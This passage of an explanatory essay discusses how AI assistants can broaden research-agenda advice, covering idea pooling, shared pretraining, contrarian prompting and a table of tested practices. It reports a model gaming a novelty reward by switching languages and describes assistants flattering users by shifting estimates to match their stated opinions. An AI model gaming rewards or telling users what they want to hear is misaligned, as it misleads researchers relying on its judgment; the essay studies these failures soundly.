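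A single model could also cover more ground by generating more ideas. As the number of ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, coverage kept improving and came close to the human level, though the models still had trouble reaching some areas that people had explored. A fair test of pooling should therefore compare the same total number of ideas from one model and from several. With so many ideas, a researcher would have to read hundreds of them or have a model filter them, and the filtering could bring back the preferences of AI judges.

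Overlapping training data matters more when a researcher wants independent judgment. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) suggests shared pretraining as one possible reason why another model adds less independent information to a group than another scientist does. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on text with different degrees of overlap, then measure how often they make the same mistakes.

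According to the same work, variety is more useful for some problems than for others. It may matter most when several good theories are quite different from each other and small improvements to one don't lead to a better theory. Choosing between research agendas may be this kind of problem, since refining an interpretability tool will not turn it into a method for supervising AI.

### Why an instruction to be contrarian is not enough

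Daniel could tell the assistant to disagree with the consensus, but it would then have its conclusion before looking at the evidence. If it argues against interpretability whether or not interpretability is the better agenda, its disagreement carries no information, and only the reasons it offers can help. Goldman gives no weight to a follower who would agree with a guru regardless, for the same reason. If the majority is right on 70 percent of two-way choices, an assistant that always reverses the majority is wrong on 70 percent of them.

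Direct tests of contrarian advice about research agendas seem to be lacking, but a related experiment shows how rewarding difference can go wrong. Li and colleagues replaced their measure of meaning with a count of four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer. The resulting model averaged 22.5 percent accuracy on a single attempt at competition mathematics, compared with 23.4 percent for quality-only training and 26.9 percent for DARLING. It had often earned the reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was. An assistant told to disagree could similarly produce objections that sound different but have no bearing on the claim.

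Yang and Shi found that optimizing for apparent novelty made claims less likely to be true, which also suggests that rewards for unpopular work need some check on its merits. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes markets for scientific ideas that would direct resources towards non-consensus research. It also calls for more research on whether AI scientists systematically favor certain kinds of ideas, since effective interventions depend on the answer.

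For Daniel, a contrarian instruction can also bring back user sycophancy. He already doubts interpretability, so an assistant that argues against the majority tells him the same thing a sycophantic one would. Ruth agrees with the majority, so she would at least hear an unwelcome argument.

Personalized advice carries a similar risk. DivAlign's profiles describe a researcher's background and publications, which are legitimate reasons to recommend different projects. But if Daniel's profile included an essay attacking interpretability, the assistant might lower its estimate of interpretability's prospects to suit him. Xu and colleagues didn't test for this. An experimenter could do so by writing pairs of profiles with the same skills and publications but opposite opinions, then checking whether the assistant gives the same estimate for both profiles in each pair, as it should.

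### Questions for a researcher to ask

Asking an assistant to "be contrarian" is less useful than asking for the strongest neglected alternative, the reason people neglect it and the result that would favor it. The assistant might tell Daniel that few people are testing whether a second AI system helps reviewers find flaws in AI-written programs, perhaps because such studies need many paid reviewers. It could propose planting flaws in 100 programs and comparing reviewers who have the second system with reviewers who don't. If both groups found the same number of flaws, the case for the alternative would weaken. An assistant with no real reason for its dissent would find it harder to name such a result.

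The evidence for this practice is thinner than for several simpler ones.

| Practice | Tests so far |
|---|---|
| Ask for several answers in one request | Tested on creative writing and simple lists, but not on research agendas |
| Pool ideas from several models, or generate many more | Tested on product ideas |
| Give the assistant a problem that people have identified and ask for solutions | Tested on product ideas, where Terwiesch and colleagues found it particularly effective |
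| Choose suggestions for a whole group, with a penalty for repetition | Tested on 95 researchers' profiles, with a model scoring the fit |
| Give agents different starting directions | Tested in two alignment studies, with conflicting results |
| Withhold your own opinion until the assistant has answered | Supported indirectly by experiments in which users' opinions changed the answers |
| Ask for the strongest neglected alternative and the result that would favor it | Not directly tested |

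To test the last practice, experimenters could collect research questions that scientists settled after an assistant's training data ended. For each question, they would ask the assistant for a neglected alternative and a result that would favor it, and separately for a contrarian suggestion. Specialists who knew the outcomes would then judge which suggestions had been worth pursuing. They should also judge unpopular ideas picked at random from the literature. If the assistant's neglected alternatives did no better than the random ideas, asking for them would add variety without helping researchers find ideas worth pursuing.
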